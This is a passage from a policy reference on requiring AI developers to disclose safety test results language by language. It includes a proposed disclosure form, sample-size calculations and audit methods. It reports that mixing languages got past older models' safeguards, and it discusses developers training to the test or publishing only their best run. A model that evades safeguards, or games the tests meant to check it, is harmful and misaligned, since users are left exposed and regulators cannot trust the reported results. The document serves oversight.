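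Ratios between languages don't measure the level of protection. Software that caught 5% of threats in each of two languages would have equal recall in both. This is another reason for a regulator to ask for counts.

### Proposals for AI models

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, recommended that the EU's AI Office require developers of models with systemic risk to report on each model's abilities in the 24 official EU languages. Developers would also report how easily people can get around the model's safeguards in any language, official or not, because an attacker can choose whichever works best. The AI Office would set minimum scores only after testers had agreed on how to measure safety. Kanepajs and colleagues point out that EU rules on carbon emissions also began with disclosure and tightened later.

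They tried such a test themselves, sending 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each official language to five leading models of the time. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered more of the harmful prompts in languages with less online text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear pattern of this kind. None of the five clearly refused more harmless prompts in such languages. The team used Google Translate and an automated judge. They checked 19 harmful prompts that had received answers in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation.

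In *Position*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) want regulators to require developers to report results by language for all AI systems in wide use. Developers would publish violation and over-refusal rates side by side, based on matched prompts and checked by fluent speakers. They would also publish the gap between English and each of the other languages, and the largest of those gaps, which an average like Anthropic's can hide.

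Part of their evidence is weak because their main figures come from a 2024 study of older models, as they acknowledge. They also cite that study for the behaviour of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a year later. The proposal doesn't depend on those figures, because it is meant to measure how large the gaps are now.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends that policymakers support multilingual datasets and transparency. In *Translating Safety* (2024), Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues recommend that developers report which languages they cover and employ annotators who know the cultures concerned. They wrote it at Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that sells multilingual models. The lab had paid native speakers of eight languages, including Serbian and Filipino, to write harmful prompts and mark each harm as global or local. Training models on the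 local examples also made them safer against the global harms.

### A disclosure form for models

The form below is original to this reference, and no regulator has adopted it. A developer would complete it for each language before releasing a model and update it every six months. Each entry addresses a weakness in the platforms' reports.

| Entry | What the developer reports for each language | Weakness in platform reports |
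|---|---|---|
| Use | Monthly users and conversations, as rounded totals | Users appear by country, and the volume of posts by language is missing |
| Languages tested | "Tested", "not tested" or "not offered", with the date and model version | X gave accuracy for only seven languages, and some platforms substituted countries |
| Prompts | How many are translations, how many native speakers wrote, and how many come from real use | Platforms chose their own samples, so their rates are not comparable |
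| Results | Harmful prompts answered and harmless prompts refused, as counts and as rates with margins of error | High accuracy hid low recall, and spam could hide threats |
| Evaluators | How many people judged answers, how well they know the language, and how often they agreed with the automated judge | The staff count treats a B2 reader and a native speaker alike |
| Filters | Recall, and the share of harmless requests blocked | YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 that is hard to interpret |
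| Incidents | Reports received, reports confirmed, and time to fix | Response times cover only the service as a whole |

A regulator needs the usage figures to interpret the incident counts. Twenty confirmed incidents in 10,000 Latvian conversations would be a rate of one in 500, while twenty in 10 million would be one in 500,000.

Developers would have to write "not tested" instead of leaving a blank, because readers can easily assume that a blank means the language was covered. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 publications, found a similar problem in research: studies of English often don't clearly document which language they studied.

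#### Where the prompts come from

Where a test's prompts come from can change its result. In the test by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers to translated requests. But Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which the same model, writing in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English is unlikely to mention those products.

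Developers should also state whether they tested mixed languages. According to the same review, one team got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time and GPT-3.5's 67% of the time by mixing languages in a single prompt. Both models are old, but much everyday writing mixes Swahili with other languages, and a test in pure Swahili would still miss it.

A filter's accuracy can also vary between dialects of the same language. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% for standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Training on dialect examples almost closed the overall gap, though the classifiers still missed more harmful text in six of the dialects. If accuracy varies this much within English, a single figure for Arabic could leave out large differences between its dialects.

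#### Results and repairs

The results should cover the model with and without its filters and standard instructions, because the instructions alone made a large difference for Claude.

For incidents, the form should include the number of open cases as well as the median repair time, because the median covers only completed repairs. If a developer fixes six of ten Estonian failures within a day and never fixes the other four, the median is still a day or less. A case should close only after the model passes a new test in the same language.

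### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1% in English and 3% in Estonian. The number of prompts a tester needs in each language to detect the gap is roughly:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The factor 7.85 follows from two common choices: the test should detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time (its power), and report a gap where none exists only 5% of the time (its significance level). For rates of 1% and 3%:

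*n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765*

A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so a tester should plan for about 770 prompts per language. Smaller gaps need many more.

| Aim | Prompts per language | Prompts for 24 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 1% from 5% | about 280 | about 6,700 |
| Tell 1% from 3% | about 770 | about 18,500 |
| Tell 1% from 3%, with a stricter standard for 23 comparisons | about 1,500 | about 36,000 |
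| Tell 1% from 2% | about 2,300 | about 56,000 |

The stricter standard reduces false alarms. Even if all 24 languages were equally safe, comparing each of the other 23 with English at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. A regulator could accept this if a false alarm led only to a second test.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. If a model answers none of 300 harmful prompts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 1%. A model with a true rate of 1% would answer none of the 300 prompts about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts. Kanepajs and colleagues used 100 per language, which was enough to look for a trend across 24 languages, but a perfect score in Latvian could still have meant a violation rate of up to 3%.

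These totals cover only harmful prompts, with all subjects combined. Measuring over-refusal with the same precision would take another 770 harmless prompts per language, bringing the total to about 37,000. Measuring a separate violation rate for each of the 16 subjects in Anthropic's test would take almost 300,000 harmful prompts. A regulator could require full samples for the most serious subjects, such as suicide, and accept wider margins of error for the rest.

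The prompts must also differ from one another. Ten rewordings of the same request reveal less than ten separate requests, so a developer should not count them as ten.

### Which languages to include

A list of the 24 official EU languages would be the easiest to enforce, because no developer could dispute it. But like the platforms' template, it would omit languages such as Arabic and Turkish.

Choosing which languages to test by number of users would protect the most people per test, but it would also tend to exclude the languages with the least data. Kanepajs and colleagues count 2.2 million people in the EU whose first mother tongue is an official language with very little online text, about 0.5% of the speakers in their table.

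For this reason, Mukherjee and Mathew would rank language communities by risk rather than by number of users. Their ranking considers how vulnerable a community is, for example to conflict, how much it relies on the service, and how badly the AI currently performs. Burmese would have ranked high in 2014, even though Facebook had only 1.2 million users in Myanmar. However, Mukherjee and Mathew do not specify how to weigh these factors, so two regulators could draw up different lists from the same facts. A regulator would also need to know how well a model works in a language before deciding whether to test it.

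The languages a company advertises are a fairer basis for holding it to account, since a company that offers a Greek interface invites Greeks to rely on its product. *Language Disparities* found that Greek, Czech and Romanian had interface support but no dedicated moderators. But a developer could escape this rule by shortening its list of advertised languages while its model kept answering in the ones it removed. Lucas and colleagues note that developers do not usually publish such a list.

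Choosing which languages to test based on users or markets would not work for deliberate misuse. Testing all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages with 770 prompts each would take 5.4 million prompts. Lucas and colleagues suggest a sample of 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of the six classes of data richness that Joshi and colleagues defined.

These methods work better in combination. A regulator could require results for the official languages and for any other language that a developer advertises or that has more than a set number of users in the EU. For misuse, it could also pick ten more languages at random each year, after the developer had finished the model, so that the developer could not prepare only for those ten.

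### Checking the answers

A completed form is only a claim. A regulator would need several ways to check it, because each method misses certain errors.

#### Hidden tests

Suppose a developer reports that its model has a violation rate of 1% in Estonian. The regulator sends the model 300 Estonian prompts that the developer has never seen. If the reported rate is right, the test should produce about three violations, and only 3% of such tests would produce seven or more. If the true rate is 3%, about 80% of tests would produce seven or more.

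Seven failures would therefore be a sensible reason to run a larger test. They should not lead directly to a fine, because a regulator that applied this rule to 24 accurate reports would wrongly flag almost one of them on average.

The regulator's hidden prompts might be harder than the developer's. To find out, the regulator could send both sets to the model in Estonian and English. If the hidden prompts raise the violation rate equally in both languages, they are probably harder. If they raise it only in Estonian, the developer may have trained the model on its Estonian test or chosen easy prompts for that test.

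#### Review by native speakers

Estonian speakers should read a sample of the answers that the developer marked as safe. A small sample proves little when violations are rare. If reviewers find no mistakes in 150 answers, up to 2% of the answers marked safe could still be harmful. If the developer reported a rate of 1%, the true rate could then be as high as about 3%. Reading 300 answers without finding a mistake would lower the 2% limit to 1%.

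Reviewers can find mistakes faster by also reading the most suspicious answers, such as those that two automated judges rate differently and those that begin with a warning. In the national institutes' test, the judge often misclassified answers that began with a warning. Reviewers still need the random sample to estimate the overall rate. They should also read the prompts, because otherwise they would count answers to harmless mistranslations, like the two in Latvian, as violations.

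#### The developer's records

Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, proposed comparing platforms' reports with the DSA Transparency Database and with the companies' internal records. Outsiders can already make the first comparison, because both sources are public. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* counted the actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules in the second half of 2025. The reports and the database should agree on this count.

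| | Actions in the transparency report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. The two numbers contradict each other, but an auditor would need YouTube's internal records to find out which is wrong.

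AI developers have no public database of this kind, so an auditor would have to start with internal records. These should include every test run, the exact model version, the evaluators' hours and language skills, and the incident files. The auditor needs every run because a developer could repeat a test and publish only the best result. If the true violation rate were 3% and a developer tested five separate samples of 770 prompts, the lowest result would be about 2.3% on average.

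Auditors can also use records to explain differences that outsiders have found. For example, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* found that Copilot had a low moderation rate in Dutch. An auditor could check whether Microsoft had trained the filter on Dutch or set a different threshold for that language.

#### Reports from users

Tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one harmful request in 10,000, a test with 770 prompts has only a 7% chance of finding a failure. Over a million similar requests, the model would fail about 100 times, and some users might report it.

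A relative, doctor or teacher may be more likely to recognise a dangerous answer than the person who received it, so the reporting system should be open to them too. It should accept reports in every language on the form and pass them to someone who can read them. The regulator could then turn confirmed cases into new hidden prompts.

A low number of reports would be poor evidence of safety, as Facebook's experience in Myanmar showed.

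### Objections to mandatory disclosure

#### Cost for small developers

Collecting the answers is cheap (Kanepajs and colleagues paid $134.54 for 24,000), so the main expense is reading them. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, 37,000 answers take about 2,460 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, reading them would cost about $123,000 per model, excluding the cost of writing the prompts. Kanepajs and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in 2024 at more than $100 million, so this testing would have added roughly 0.1%.

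A start-up that adapted an existing model for $50,000 could not afford testing every language. It could instead test only the languages in which it sells its product, for about $5,100 each, and rely on the original developer's form for the rest. The regulator could supply the prompts. Kanepajs and colleagues propose requiring reports at first only for models with systemic risk, which would avoid most of the problem.

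#### Training to the test

Developers could train a model to pass a known set of test prompts without making it safer in general. Keeping the prompts secret reduces this risk, but the developer's servers receive them when the regulator runs the test. The regulator could use each prompt only once or run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor.

Some preparation for a regulator's test would be welcome because it would also protect users. A developer that expected Estonian questions about suicide, but didn't know their wording, might train its model on thousands of varied examples, which would make the model safer for Estonian users.

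#### A guide to weak spots

Criminals could use a public table to find the languages with the weakest coverage. The regulator could let developers file the table confidentially, provided that they publish a version within 90 days. For subjects such as biological weapons, the public version could state only which languages the developer had tested.

The deadline matters because permanent secrecy would mostly keep the results from people who need them for legitimate reasons. Criminals can easily run their own tests, but an Estonian school choosing a chatbot would find it much harder to write the prompts and judge the answers.

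#### Withdrawal from small languages

A developer might block Maltese rather than pay to test it. This concern is reasonable because market forces have not brought enough investment to languages with little data, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* argues. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no developer that had cut off a whole language, although companies had restricted features such as image generation.

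The risk of developers withdrawing would be small as long as regulators accepted "not tested" as an answer. It would grow if regulators set minimum scores, because a developer could then avoid a penalty by withdrawing. Public money for test prompts and training data would lower the cost of staying, and sixteen EU member states already belong to an alliance that supports language data. The datasets need not be large. Kanepajs and colleagues cite research in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, more than halved the success rate of attacks on a model.

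#### Responsibility for open-weight models

After people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot see how they use it, which filters they add or what goes wrong, so no single company could complete the whole form. The developer could report the languages, prompts, results and evaluators for the version it released, and a company that offers the model to the public would report use, filters and incidents.

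Anyone who substantially changes a model and offers it to the public should also repeat the tests. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards, even though the training data was harmless. A team that trained a model to improve its Maltese could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

A regulator could not realistically collect a form from everyone who runs a downloaded model at home. The developer's results from testing the model without filters are therefore especially important for open-weight models, because many users will have no protection beyond the model itself.
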